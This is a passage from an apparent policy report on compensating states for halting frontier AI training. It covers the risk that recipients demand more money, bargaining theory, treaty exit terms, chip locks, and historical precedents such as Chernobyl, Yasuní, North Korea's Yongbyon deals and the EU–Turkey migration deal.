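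The payers could make their refusal more credible with a clause that gives every recipient any increase that one of them negotiates. Everyone would then know that, with ten recipients, an increase for one state would cost the payers ten times that amount. The clause would help less if payers believed that a single state's training could cause a catastrophe, because they might then pay almost anything to stop it.

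### When a demand for more money is fair

A recipient may ask for more because restraint has become more expensive. If AI services become more valuable and the value of resuming training rises to $12 billion a year, a state that receives $10 billion loses $2 billion a year by staying in the agreement. It would leave even if it had no hope of a better offer. A payment below $12 billion cannot keep it in the agreement, so asking for that much is fair.

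If the resumption value is still $8 billion, the state would lose by training openly and would do it only to frighten the payers, which is closer to extortion. The state could reply, with some justification, that at the present price the payers gain $10 billion a year from the deal while it gains $2 billion.

Only the state knows how much resuming training is worth to it, so outsiders can't tell the two kinds of demand apart. Barron and Guo (2019) study a similar problem in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*. In their model, a manager deals with a series of workers, each of whom can warn later workers if the manager fails to pay. A worker who has done nothing can demand payment by threatening to send the same warning, so the manager pays idle and hard-working workers alike, and nobody works. A reliable public signal of effort solves the problem, but a noisy one only reduces it.

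A recipient state threatens to train, whereas those workers threaten to lie. But payers would also be rewarding the threat if they raised the price for any state that made one, whatever its record. They could refuse to discuss a higher price until the verifier has certified that the state complied in the latest period, and then ask for evidence that its costs have risen. If some training sites are hidden, the verifier will make errors, so some violators would still be able to negotiate.

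### What each side earns during the talks

How much a threat to resume training can raise the payment depends on what each side receives while they negotiate. A simple assumption is that two equally strong bargainers each get what they would receive during the talks, plus half of the gain from an agreement.

Suppose the recipient trains openly during the talks. It earns $8 billion a year and the payers get nothing. An agreement would create $20 billion of value, $12 billion more than the recipient earns alone. Splitting that gain equally gives the recipient $6 billion on top of its $8 billion, so the price is $14 billion.

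Now suppose the state must keep training halted and the payers must continue the $10 billion payments until the talks end. Both sides keep the benefits of the present deal during the talks, so neither gains by waiting and the price stays at $10 billion. The state could threaten to leave the deal for good and earn $8 billion by resuming training, but this would not affect the price, because the payers would not believe that it would give up $10 billion for $8 billion. If resuming training becomes worth $12 billion, the threat is believable, and the payers must offer $12 billion to keep the state in the deal. They need not offer more, because the state would then gain nothing by leaving.

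| What happens during the talks | Price if training openly is worth $8 billion a year | Price if it is worth $12 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient trains and the payers pay nothing | $14 billion | $16 billion |
| The recipient stays halted and the payers keep paying $10 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| The recipient stays halted and the payers pay nothing | $8 billion | $12 billion |

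A bargainer's outside option is what it gets by ending the talks for good. Under what economists call the outside-option principle, this option sets a minimum price but otherwise has no effect, whereas income during the talks shifts the price directly.

The last row of the table shows a risk for recipients. If the state keeps its training halted while the payers owe nothing, they get its restraint for free and have little reason to settle quickly. They pay only because they fear the state will leave the agreement, so the price falls to $8 billion. At that price, the state has nothing to lose by violating the limit.

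Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the outside-option principle in a laboratory in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Pairs of players took turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank with each delay. One player could instead leave with a fixed sum of £0, £2 or £4, depending on the version. Under the principle, the £2 option should make no difference to a roughly equal split, and the £4 option should bring the player about £4. The settlements fitted these predictions much better than the common view that the player should get the fixed sum plus half of the rest, which is £4.50 with the £2 option and £5.50 with the £4 option.

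Later results are mixed. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied several features of the game at once and found that the data largely refuted the theory's predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and many pairs wasted money. But when the predictions changed, behaviour still tended to change with them, so the theory predicted the direction of a change better than its size.

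Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, tested whether it matters who can leave a negotiation and when. In theory, a bargainer who can leave as soon as the other side rejects an offer has much more power, because the offer is effectively "take it or leave it". The experiment supported this once Sloof allowed for players who disliked unequal outcomes. A long notice period for leaving an AI agreement should weaken such an ultimatum. But the players knew the size of the prize and what each could get elsewhere, while governments bargaining over AI would have to guess at both.

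The same arithmetic shows that the state's leverage comes from its ability to train, not from the conditions on the payment. Suppose the fund paid the state $10 billion a year unconditionally. The state could earn another $8 billion by training openly, then ask what the payers would give it to stop. By the equal-bargaining rule, they would offer $14 billion more. They would then be paying $24 billion a year, which is more than the restraint is worth to them, because they could not take back the first $10 billion. An unconditional payment lets the state train without losing the payment, while a conditional one at least makes the state give up the payment if it trains.

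### Restraint as a hostage

Payers may also provoke the threat by delaying payment. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, asks why rich countries don't pay to conserve tropical forests if they value the forests more than the owners value cutting them down. He answers that, unlike someone who must buy a car to drive it, a buyer of conservation already has what it wants while the forest is standing, and so has no reason to pay then.

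Harstad illustrates the problem with a Roman legend. A woman offered the last king of Rome nine books of prophecy, and he refused her price. She burned three and asked the same price for the other six. He laughed, she burned three more, and he paid the original price for the last three.

In Harstad's model, the buyer decides each period whether to pay, and if he doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut the forest. If the buyer were certain to pay next period, the owner would wait for the money, and the buyer would see no need to pay now. If the buyer were never going to pay, the owner would cut at once, so the buyer would rush to pay. Both sides must therefore be unpredictable, with the buyer paying just often enough to make waiting worthwhile for the owner, and the owner cutting just often enough to make the buyer willing to pay.

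Harstad gives formulas for these chances when the buyer rents conservation for one period at a time, which is closest to yearly payments for restraint. With v for the resumption value, p for the price, E for the yearly value of restraint to the payers and r for the discount rate, they are:

chance that the payers pay in a given year = (1 + r) × v / p

chance that the state resumes in an unpaid year = r × p / ((1 + r) × E − p)

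At a 10% discount rate and a price of $10 billion, the payers in the running example would pay in 88% of years, and the state would resume training in about 8% of unpaid years. The chance of a breakdown would be about 1% a year, or 10% over ten years. At $14 billion, the payers would pay in only 63% of years, the state would resume in 17.5% of unpaid years, and the chance of a breakdown within ten years would be 49%. A higher price makes a breakdown more likely because the payers need to face a greater risk of resumption before they will pay, and the state is willing to wait longer for a larger payment.

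In the model, the owner also has an incentive to make cutting more profitable, for instance by building roads for loggers. If resuming training were worth $1 billion more to the state in the example, its expected payoff would rise by $1.1 billion, even if it never resumed training. A recipient might therefore build data centres or recruit researchers to improve its bargaining position. It would gain nothing by making its restraint more valuable to the payers, because they would respond by paying less often.

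The problem is worse with several buyers, because each hopes that another will pay and the owner has to cut faster to get any of them to pay. For AI, this favours a single fund over separate payments from each government.

How much of this applies to an AI agreement depends on whether the payers can avoid negotiating. Harstad acknowledges that his results require a buyer who can, and that a buyer who couldn't would settle immediately. A contract with payment dates removes much of the problem, at least until a parliament has to approve the money. The results also require that failed talks end in cutting. If the owner were no more likely to cut after a failed negotiation than before it, the price would fall to the value of cutting and the buyer would always pay.

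In Harstad's earlier version of the model (2011), also called *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, the owner names the price, and the forest is certain to disappear if both sides are patient. Letting recipients set their own price looks like the worst arrangement in either version. But in the simplest form of the 2011 model, a buyer with any bargaining power at all is certain to pay, and at the lowest possible price. The model is better evidence that delay is tempting than of how often deals would collapse. Cutting down a forest is also final, whereas a state that resumes training can stop again, although it keeps the models it has trained.

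Harstad compares renting a forest with buying it outright. Buying ends the bargaining for good, but the buyer then has to guard the forest. If the buyer rents instead, the owner guards the forest, but the two sides have to keep bargaining. Renting is better when guarding would cost the buyer a lot, cutting the forest is profitable, and conservation is worth comparatively little to the buyer. This fits the general pattern that governments own national parks at home and pay by the year to conserve forests abroad.

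A single payment cannot permanently secure a state's restraint, because the state can acquire more chips later. Payers could, however, buy the chips it already has. At the 2025 price used earlier, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, less than a third of one year's payment, and they would be easy to guard in a payer's own data centre. The state would surely ask for much more, since it would also be giving up its claim to future payments. If it could not replace its chips, buying them might still be cheaper than making ten years of payments.

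### Why payers may want a recipient with some power

*Conservation Agreements* (Gjertsen, Groves and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason for payers to leave recipients some bargaining power. The paper models a conservation group that pays a village to protect a natural resource the village could otherwise exploit. No court enforces the deal. The group learns about a violation only if it pays for an inspection, and the two sides can renegotiate at the start of every period.

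After a violation, both sides still gain by cooperating, so they renegotiate and continue. The village is punished with a worse deal, which hurts only if it normally gets a good one. A village with no bargaining power would get only what it could earn by exploiting the resource, whether or not it had complied. It would then have nothing to lose by violating the agreement, and cooperation would collapse.

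Giving the village more power therefore raises the total value of the deal, because the group can inspect less often. The table applies the model to the running example. It assumes a discount rate of 10%, a gain of $8 billion from violating the deal for a year, and inspections that cost $1 billion and always detect a violation.

| Recipient's share of the gains from bargaining | How often the payers must inspect |
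|---|---|
| 5% | Cooperation fails |
| 25% | 30% of years |
| 50% | 15% of years |
| 75% | 10% of years |

If inspections found only half of violations, the recipient would need about 88% of the gains for cooperation to continue. This restates the compliance condition, since a recipient with more bargaining power has more at stake.

As the recipient's bargaining power rises from zero, both sides gain at first, but beyond some point the payers lose more through the higher price than they save on inspections. Gjertsen and colleagues remark that the paying group would ideally bargain hard at the start and then commit itself to being a weak negotiator. Payers could do roughly that by fixing a price for ten years and giving up the right to reopen it.

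Gjertsen and colleagues compare the model with three real agreements. In Cambodia, Conservation International promised the Chumnoab commune eight water buffalo, a contribution to a teacher's pay and other benefits for protecting about 6,500 hectares of forest from May 2006. In the first year, villagers cleared about 12 hectares. They first blamed unclear boundaries, then admitted the violation. The two sides replaced the agreed penalty with a milder one. The commune protected another 12 hectares, gave up the cleared land after one season and received two buffalo the next year instead of four. It complied for the following two years, until land reform superseded the agreement.

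From 2003, two conservation organisations paid three villages in Laos a few hundred dollars a year to protect a rare deer, on condition that its numbers rose. After the first year the numbers had not changed, and after the second they had apparently fallen and rice fields had spread into the deer's habitat. The organisations paid both times, without any threat from the villagers, because they feared losing the villagers' cooperation and the villages needed the money for school expenses. The organisations soon gave up on the scheme.

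A community at a lagoon in Mexico where grey whales breed has received about $25,000 a year since 2005 for limiting coastal development. An independent foundation holds the money, and a conservation group inspects twice a year. By the time of the study, the community had complied every year and had turned down the chance of larger payments. It also earned money from fishing and tourism, which depend on the lagoon. Gjertsen and colleagues expected the community to renegotiate once a new paved road and electricity made the land more valuable, as we would predict when the resumption value rises.

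These cases are examples of how such bargaining can go, and Gjertsen and colleagues do not treat them as a statistical test. In Cambodia, a mild, agreed penalty preserved a deal that the full penalty might have ended. But clearing a field is visible and reversible, unlike a prohibited training run.

### Payment in place of weapons

The ability to resume training can also protect a recipient, because it gives the payers a reason to keep their promises. Spaniel (2019) makes this argument about nuclear weapons in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*. He asks whether a state can credibly buy out a rival's weapons programme for years when it might stop paying at any time.

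Suppose a nuclear arsenal would let a state extract concessions worth $10 billion a year from its rival, and would cost $2 billion a year to build and keep. The state would net $8 billion a year by building it, so if the rival offers $9 billion a year not to build, both do better under the deal than if the state armed. The rival keeps paying because the state could still build the arsenal.

According to *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel's own summary on Game Theory 101, states get concessions only if they can credibly threaten to build weapons. A state that fears a preventive attack or finds weapons too expensive cannot make that threat credibly and gets nothing. A coalition willing to bomb data centres to enforce AI training limits might therefore offer a weak state no money.

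Spaniel also identifies a way these deals can fail. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016) summarises it: a state may build nuclear weapons anyway if it expects to lose the ability to do so later. Once that ability is gone, its rival has no reason to keep paying. A recipient whose chips are ageing under an embargo could reason the same way and resume training while it still can.

The theory is open to other objections. It treats weapons mainly as a way to extract concessions, but governments may want them for prestige, domestic politics or protection against a third country, and the payer cannot supply those things. Payments also reward states for getting close to a bomb, which may encourage others to start weapons programs. The historical evidence is also thin. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) notes that President Kennedy expected as many as 25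 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but that there are only about nine. It accepts that many factors kept the number down, so payments can explain only part of the difference.

A prohibited AI training run can take little more than a day, whereas a weapons programme usually takes years and leaves the rival time to improve its offer. However, in Spaniel's model the two sides have only the saved cost of an arms build-up to divide. An AI agreement may also lower the payers' risk of catastrophe, which should leave more room for a deal.

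### Terms that weaken the threat

A price formula can allow for fair claims to a higher payment without reopening the agreement. The fund might pay $2 billion a year more than an independent estimate of the resumption value. If that value rose from $8 billion to $12 billion, the payment would rise from $10 billion to $14 billion without any threats, and if it fell to $5 billion, the payment would fall to $7 billion. The estimate should use world prices for chips and AI services, because if it depended on the state's own data centres, the state would gain by building more of them, as in Harstad's model.

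The formula needs regular correction, because an estimate more than $2 billion too low would lead the state to leave. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would hold a review conference every three years. At the rate of progress they cite, the computation needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold in that time, so the price would need more frequent reviews. Recipients would also want a vote, since the draft lets ordinary members recommend amendments but does not require the council to adopt them.

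While a dispute lasts, the state should be required to keep its training halted and the payers to keep paying the old amount. As the bargaining table shows, imposing only one of these duties favours one side. If arbitrators later decided that the state's costs had risen, they could backdate a higher payment so that the state would not lose money by waiting. The duty to keep training halted would still need a means of enforcement, such as the withheld $10 billion.

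Payers can also limit the ability to resume training. Scher and colleagues mention several methods that their draft does not include. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters that would let them shut those clusters down permanently. New chips could contain locks that stop them working unless several parties keep renewing a licence. States could also move important hardware to third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner left the agreement.

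Suppose locks of this kind reduced the resumption value from $8 billion to $2 billion a year. Even if the state trained during the talks, equal bargaining would then give it $11 billion instead of $14 billion. At the existing price of $10 billion, its stake over ten years would rise from $20 billion to $80 billion, so the locks would also deter many more secret violations. No other term does as much to both limit the renegotiated payment and deter violations. But hardware locks for this purpose need further development, and they would not affect chips that the state had hidden.

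### Leaving the agreement

The exit terms limit the strength of a threat to withdraw. Under the draft treaty, a member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the other members may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence.

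A state that followed these rules would leave with almost nothing to train on, so withdrawal would be a threat only if the state kept its chips and ignored the rules. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also say the duty to remove hardware goes beyond any withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties. The 12 months' notice has a precedent in the Outer Space Treaty, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

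A year's notice still gives both sides time to settle and prevents a state from making a demand one day and lawfully training the next. However, a state might give notice only to frighten the payers, bargain for 11 months and then cancel the notice. If it received its $10 billion as usual, it would lose nothing by doing this. The payers could put the money for the notice year into a holding account and release it when the state cancelled its notice or handed over its chips.

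Strict exit terms also make joining less attractive. A government that must give up its data centres if it leaves will want a higher price at the start, or a shorter commitment.

### Payers who cut the price

Payers can also try to change the deal, although most of these terms assume that the recipient will be the one to do so. Once a state has locked or surrendered its chips, payers can press it to accept less. If resuming training is now worth only $2 billion a year to the state, the payers could cut the payment from $10 billion to $3 billion, and the state would still do better by staying in the deal.

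The state might therefore refuse to disable anything, or resume training before it lost the chance, as Spaniel's argument implies. Harstad mentions villagers in the Solomon Islands who agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins. Their ability to kill dolphins was their only means of enforcing the contract.

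Cutting the price to $3 billion a year would be short-sighted for the payers as well. They would save $7 billion a year, but the state's stake over ten years would be only $10 billion, a third of what it takes to deter the secret violation in the example. The state would therefore have a reason to hide a data centre.

A fair agreement would bind both sides to the price formula and require the payers to put money in escrow at least a year ahead. It could also let the state recover its hardware if the payers default. After two missed payments in a row, a third country holding the chips could return them, or the licences could renew automatically. The state could then resume training if the payers broke the agreement, but could not easily threaten to do so to get more money while the payers complied.

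The host country might be as open to pressure as a bank holding an escrow account. The guarantee would also weaken as the chips aged. After five years, returned H100s might be of little use for frontier training, so the payers would need to promise newer chips or cash as well. They are unlikely to promise newer chips, because a state that had just left the agreement would then receive better hardware than it gave up. A cash guarantee seems more realistic, provided it is large enough to make defaulting more expensive than paying.

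## States that asked for more to keep a paid restraint

Ukraine, Ecuador, North Korea, Turkey and Brazil have all asked foreign governments to pay them for not doing something, and warned or implied that they would otherwise do it. Officials speaking for Chinese chemical plants have done the same. These cases show how such demands end, but not how often paid states make them, because the list excludes states that took the money and complied without asking for more.

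### Chernobyl's last reactors

Nine years after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, two other reactors there still supplied 5% of Ukraine's electricity. In April 1995 President Leonid Kuchma promised to close the plant by 2000 and asked the West to help fund a gas-fired replacement. The plant's director thought this would cost $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Is Due to Be Closed by the Year 2000*.

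That December, the G7 group of rich countries and the European Commission signed an agreement with Ukraine. The *Memorandum of Understanding between The Governments of The G-7 Countries* listed $498 million in grants and about $1.8 billion in loans, some of which still depended on feasibility studies. It set no payment dates and did not tie any of the money to steps towards closure. The two sides agreed only to review progress at least once a year.

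Ukraine's outgoing environment minister said the country had received only $230 million of the $2 billion it needed to close the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In July 1998 the government announced that it would delay the closure unless the G7 funded two unfinished reactors elsewhere in Ukraine, at a cost of $1.2 billion. Western diplomats called this "nuclear blackmail", according to the Financial Post's *Ukraine 'blackmailing' West for nuclear reactors* (1998).

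That seems a little unfair, because the 1995 memorandum listed the same two reactors as priority projects. Ukraine was mostly demanding money that the G7 had already said it would try to find. The Kyiv Post's *Is the West pushing nuclear power on Ukraine?* describes letters in which Ukrainian leaders said they had wanted a conventional power station and that Western governments had insisted on the reactors.

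Ukraine probably could not have carried out the threat for long. The head of its nuclear power company said one idle reactor at Chernobyl could run for another five to seven years after modest repairs. But the environment ministry told the cabinet that there were no grounds for restarting it, or for running the last working reactor beyond 2000.

Kudrik (1999) reported that Germany failed to endorse $435 million for the replacement reactors in June 1999, and that Kuchma was still linking the closure to their completion. A year later, during a visit by President Bill Clinton, Kuchma gave way and set 15 December 2000 as the closing date, although nobody had yet funded the reactors. Clinton pledged $80 million for safety work at the site and other energy projects, according to Modern Power Systems.

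The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) approved a $215 million loan for the two reactors eight days before the closure. Campaigners against the loan wrote in Nuclear Monitor's *EBRD approves K2R4 loan* (2000) that some large member states had voted for it only because Ukraine threatened to delay the closure. By then Chernobyl's last reactor had shut down for safety reasons, and Ukraine's regulator was refusing to let it restart. If the campaigners were right, those states gave in to a threat that Ukraine could hardly have carried out.

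Ukraine never received the loan. By closing Chernobyl, it met the first of the bank's four conditions for final approval, but it had to meet about 30 more before any money arrived (RFE/RL, 2001). Nuclear Engineering International reported that Ukraine rejected the terms, objecting especially to a 30% rise in electricity prices, and turned to Russia for funding. By July 2004, Ukraine's power company had almost finished both reactors, and the European lenders were offering only $125 million for safety improvements (Dalton, 2004, *EBRD Backs Ukraine's K2-R4 Safety Upgrade*).

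The payers got Chernobyl closed without paying for the reactors, which looks like a success for conditional payment. But a future recipient, such as a state asked to destroy its chips, might reasonably conclude that it should get the money before giving up anything it can't take back.

### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of Ecuador's reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In return, he asked other countries for at least $3.6 billion, half the income Ecuador would lose, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. A trust fund run with the United Nations Development Programme opened in August 2010. Large contributors would receive certificates that entitled them to a refund if Ecuador drilled.

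By August 2013 the fund had collected $13 million and received pledges for another $116 million, according to Amazon Watch. Together, these were less than 4% of what Ecuador had asked for. The fundraising team had spent $7.3 million. Correa ended the scheme and opened the field to drilling, telling Ecuadorians that "we weren't asking for charity" (PBS (2013)).

Correa may never have been fully committed to the offer. Martinez-Alier, Bassey and Bond (2013) accuse him of undermining it from inside the government since 2009. Potential donors who noticed this had good reason to doubt that their money would buy anything permanent, and each could also hope that the others would pay. Ecuador's price was low, since accepting it would have left the country $3.6 billion worse off unless it valued the forest at least that much. Many Ecuadorians apparently did, since polls at the time showed 90% in favour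 of leaving the oil in the ground.

Ecuador's state oil company began pumping in 2016. In August 2023 about 59% of voters chose to end drilling in the field within a year. The government closed the first wells in August 2024, but said closing the rest would take about five more years. Voters thus accepted, without compensation, a restraint that foreign governments had declined to pay for, although much of the damage had been done by then.

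Ecuador was making an opening offer, not raising the price of a restraint that someone had already bought. The case does show what can happen if payers refuse a state with a high resumption value. Drilling took about three years to begin, whereas a prohibited training run can take little more than a day.

### North Korea sells the freeze again

After the 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea restarted its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon and tested a bomb. In February 2007 it agreed to shut the reactor down again. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a Congressional Research Service report, North Korea would receive a first shipment of fuel oil for the shutdown. More energy aid and the end of some American sanctions would follow once it had disabled its plutonium plants and declared its nuclear activities. All this aid was to be worth a million tonnes of heavy fuel oil,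 two years' supply under the 1994 deal.

North Korea submitted the declaration in June 2008 and blew up the reactor's cooling tower. In August, it stopped disabling the plants because the United States had not removed it from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The United States wanted to settle the rules for inspections first. North Korea then began to restore the equipment, had the inspectors' seals removed, and barred inspectors from the plant that extracts plutonium.

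On 11 October the United States took North Korea off the list, and the disabling resumed within days. Through a partial and reversible breach, North Korea had won in less than two months a concession that ordinary diplomacy might not have delivered so soon. As with Ukraine, though, it was demanding something it had already been promised, and the dispute was over whether it had earned it yet.

The dispute about inspections resumed almost at once. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), the talks had stalled over verification by mid-December, although the United States had delivered all 200,000 tonnes of oil it had promised and the other payers were matching their shipments to North Korea's progress. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch, and tested a second bomb the following month.

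By then the payers had delivered about three-quarters of the promised energy aid, equivalent to roughly 430,000 tonnes of oil a year over the 21-month shutdown. The 1994 deal had promised 500,000 tonnes a year and two power reactors. North Korea had received aid twice for the same restraint, but no more fuel per year the second time. It had more plutonium by the second deal because it had extracted some between the two.

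On 29 February 2012, in its third such deal, North Korea agreed to pause nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and uranium enrichment at Yongbyon, and to readmit inspectors, in return for 240,000 tonnes of food from the United States. Sixteen days later, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite. The United States had warned that this would end the deal, since such rockets use much the same technology as long-range missiles. The launch failed in April, and the United States cancelled the food aid before delivering any. North Korea tested a third bomb in February 2013 and restarted the Yongbyon reactor later that year.

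Paying only after performance saved the United States the cost of the food, but it did not produce lasting restraint. North Korea evidently cared more about the rocket than about 240,000 tonnes of food, and no schedule of payments could have changed that. It could keep asking to be paid for restraint because the payers never removed the reactor or its fuel from the country. A fund that leaves chips in place faces the same risk of repeated demands.

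### Turkey opens its border

More than 850,000 people crossed from Turkey to Greece by sea in 2015. That November, European Union leaders offered President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan €3 billion over two years to help keep migrants and refugees in Turkey. According to minutes that a Greek website later published, he replied that he could open the gates to Greece and Bulgaria at any time and put the refugees on buses.

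Under a joint statement in March 2016, Turkey agreed to stop crossings to the Greek islands and take back people who reached them. The EU promised €6 billion, along with visa-free travel and faster membership talks if Turkey met further conditions. This was double the earlier offer, but the EU made half available for 2016–2017 and half for 2018–2019, according to EU Reporter's *EU aid for refugees in Türkiye* (2024). The yearly rate was therefore still €1.5 billion. Sea crossings fell to about 30,000 in 2017.

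In late February 2020, after an air strike killed more than 30 Turkish soldiers in Syria, Turkey announced that it would no longer stop people from leaving for Europe. Thousands gathered at the land border with Greece. President Erdoğan wanted European support in Syria as well as more money. Greece blocked the crossing and stopped accepting asylum applications for a month, and the EU promised Greece up to €700 million. Turkey cleared the camp at the border about a month after the announcement, as the pandemic spread.

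Turkey carried out its threat and gained little at first. The EU later found another €3 billion elsewhere in its budget to continue the main refugee projects, and announced €1 billion more in December 2024. It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the threat. Turkey was still hosting more than three million Syrians when the original money ran out, so the EU had a reason to keep paying anyway.

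The EU's aid was formally conditional on Turkey keeping to the 2016 statement, according to EU Reporter. But Turkey stopped taking people back from the Greek islands in March 2020, citing the pandemic, and did not resume for years. The EU kept paying throughout. Most of the money supported refugees' schooling, health care and living costs, so withholding it would have hurt them and perhaps given them a reason to leave for Europe. If an AI fund paid for a recipient's hospitals, payers would find it just as hard to stop paying.

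### How often migration threats succeed

Kelly Greenhill, the political scientist who has studied such threats most closely, calls them "coercive engineered migration" (Nahabedian (2025), in *Dr. Kelly Greenhill on the Weaponization of Migration*). In her 2010 book *Weapons of Mass Migration*, she counted at least 56 attempts between 1951 and 2006, about one a year. Those making the threats achieved at least some of their aims in about 73% of cases, and nearly all of their aims in about 57%.

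*Migrants as a Weapons System* (2023), a law journal article that draws on Greenhill's data, says that the method works especially well for weak states against liberal democracies, where accepting many refugees at once divides voters. A state with no large refugee population to hold back can still use the method by bringing people in. Banulescu-Bogdan (2026) describes in testimony how Belarus did this by issuing tourist visas to people who could then cross into the EU. The EU responded in 2021 with sanctions, and Poland built a fence.

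The 73% success rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Greenhill included an attempt only if there was enough evidence that someone had created or threatened a movement of people to win concessions. A threat made in private may leave no such evidence, whether it worked or not. If 40 such threats were missing from the count, the success rate would be 43% if they had all failed and 84% if they had all succeeded. States also presumably threaten when they expect to win, so the rate for a state picked at random should be lower.

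Most of the 56 cases also did not involve a restraint that somebody was already paying for. A training run in a distant data centre would not divide the payers' voters as the arrival of refugees does, although it might frighten their security services more. Greenhill's 73% is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI threat would succeed.

### Brazil's forest and China's waste gas

In April 2021 Brazil's environment minister, Ricardo Salles, asked for $1 billion in foreign aid to cut deforestation in the Amazon by 30% to 40% (Reuters' *Brazil seeks $1 bln in foreign aid to curb Amazon deforestation* (2021)). He wanted the money "up front", according to The Hill's *Brazil wants U.S. to pay not to raze Amazon*. Salles weakened his position by saying that, without the aid, Brazil would pay for the work from its national budget (Agência Brasil's *Plan against illegal deforestation in Brazil to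 cost $1 bi* (2021)).

Brazil did not receive the $1 billion, and the Amazon Fund stayed suspended. Deforestation in 2021 was the highest since 2006, according to Brazilian government data cited in the Wilson Center's *Brazil-U.S. Dialogue on Sustainability and Climate Change* (2022). Clearing had been rising for years, so Brazil was probably continuing its existing policy rather than punishing donors for refusing.

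The Chinese threat was blunter and concerned HFC-23, a waste gas from making a common refrigerant. A tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, factories earned carbon credits for burning the gas and sold them to companies and governments in rich countries. When the EU moved to stop accepting these credits, an official at the Chinese fund that received part of the income said that without trading, "they'll stop incinerating the gases". The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China threat to vent super greenhouse gases in bid to extort billions* quotes the remark, and Carbon Market Watch's *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010) reports a similar earlier one.

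The EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013 anyway. That year the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Explosion of Super Greenhouse Gases Expected Over Next Decade* reported that many Chinese and Indian plants were releasing the gas or threatening to release it unless someone paid them. Destroying the gas costs little, and an international treaty now requires countries to do it. Even so, factories worldwide released 14,000 tonnes in 2023, five times what countries had reported, according to Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*.

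### Did the conditions create the threats?

| Case | What the state or its officials wanted | Did they carry out the threat? | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1998–2000 | $1.2 billion for two reactors | No | Loan approved but never paid |
| Ecuador, 2007–2013 | $3.6 billion | Yes, from 2016 | $13 million |
| North Korea, 2008 | Removal from the US terrorism list | Yes, for under two months | Removal from the list |
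| Turkey, 2020 | More money and support in Syria | Yes, for about a month | Little at first, €3 billion later |
| Brazil, 2021 | $1 billion in advance | Clearing rose, as it already had | Not the $1 billion |
| Chinese plants, 2010–2013 | Continued carbon credits | Some did | The EU stopped accepting the credits |

Only North Korea won a quick and clear concession, and its demand was for something that the payers had already promised and that cost them no money. The large cash demands mostly failed or brought in money so slowly that other causes could explain the payments. These results are more encouraging for payers than Greenhill's figures, but six cases are far too few to show that cash demands usually fail.

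In most of these cases, the state had leverage before any payment because the payers already faced the danger. Chernobyl was already running, Erdoğan threatened to open the border before the EU had agreed to pay, and North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year before its first deal. With Ukraine, the payers began the bargaining: Western governments had withheld credits for its fuel imports until it agreed to close the plant.

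HFC-23 is the exception. Factories released the gas as ordinary waste and had no reason to threaten anyone with it until the credits made it valuable. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked*, many plants produced exactly as much of the gas as the scheme would reward, and two produced less in periods when they could not earn credits. The payments did help to create the threat in this case, because they rose with the amount of gas a plant had to destroy. An AI fund that paid for each idle chip would likewise encourage states to buy chips. A fixed payment for keeping to the training limit would not, unless states expected a larger stock of chips to get them a better offer next time.

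*Smokestack diplomacy* (Darst, 2001) examines Western payments for environmental protection in the Soviet Union and five of its successor states. The successor states generally acted on cross-border pollution only when somebody paid them. But Darst found just two clear cases of environmental blackmail, Chernobyl and a Russian threat to keep dumping radioactive waste at sea, and concluded that blackmail is rare because it requires many conditions to hold at once. He also warned that subsidies could keep dirty plants open longer or encourage governments to take risks that others would pay to remove.

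It is unknown whether conditions on payments deter states from threatening to end a restraint unless they are paid more, because a deterred threat leaves no record. The closest comparison is the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, which has paid developing countries under strict conditions for decades and has faced few public threats of this kind. But its recipients could buy substitutes for the banned chemicals, which made resuming production much less attractive.

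### The nearest match to idle chips

North Korea's position at Yongbyon in 2008 most resembles that of a state with idle AI chips. The equipment was intact, inspectors were watching it, and North Korea could begin to bring it back into use while demanding a better deal. North Korea also had a second, hidden programme, as a state might with AI. Its brief interruption in 2008 closely resembles the three-month demonstration in the running example.

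Payers would have much less time to respond if a state restarted its chips than they had with North Korea's reactor. American officials expected that reversing the disablement would take North Korea about a year, and the reactor then needed roughly another year to produce plutonium for one bomb. Payers could watch the work and negotiate while it continued. A state that switched on 10,000 H100s could train a prohibited model before negotiations began. Physical measures that slow a restart, such as storing the chips' network equipment in another country, may therefore be more useful to a fund than a larger payment.

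Other differences favour the payers. North Korea built its own reactor and wanted bombs to protect itself from the governments paying it, so fuel oil was a poor substitute. The states that an AI fund could realistically restrain mostly want income, and they import their chips. If they broke the agreement, they would risk losing trade and being left with ageing chips. Their motives may be closer to those of Turkey, which wanted money and political help and had little use for an open border in itself. However, a state cannot undo the training of a model in the way that Turkey could close its border again.
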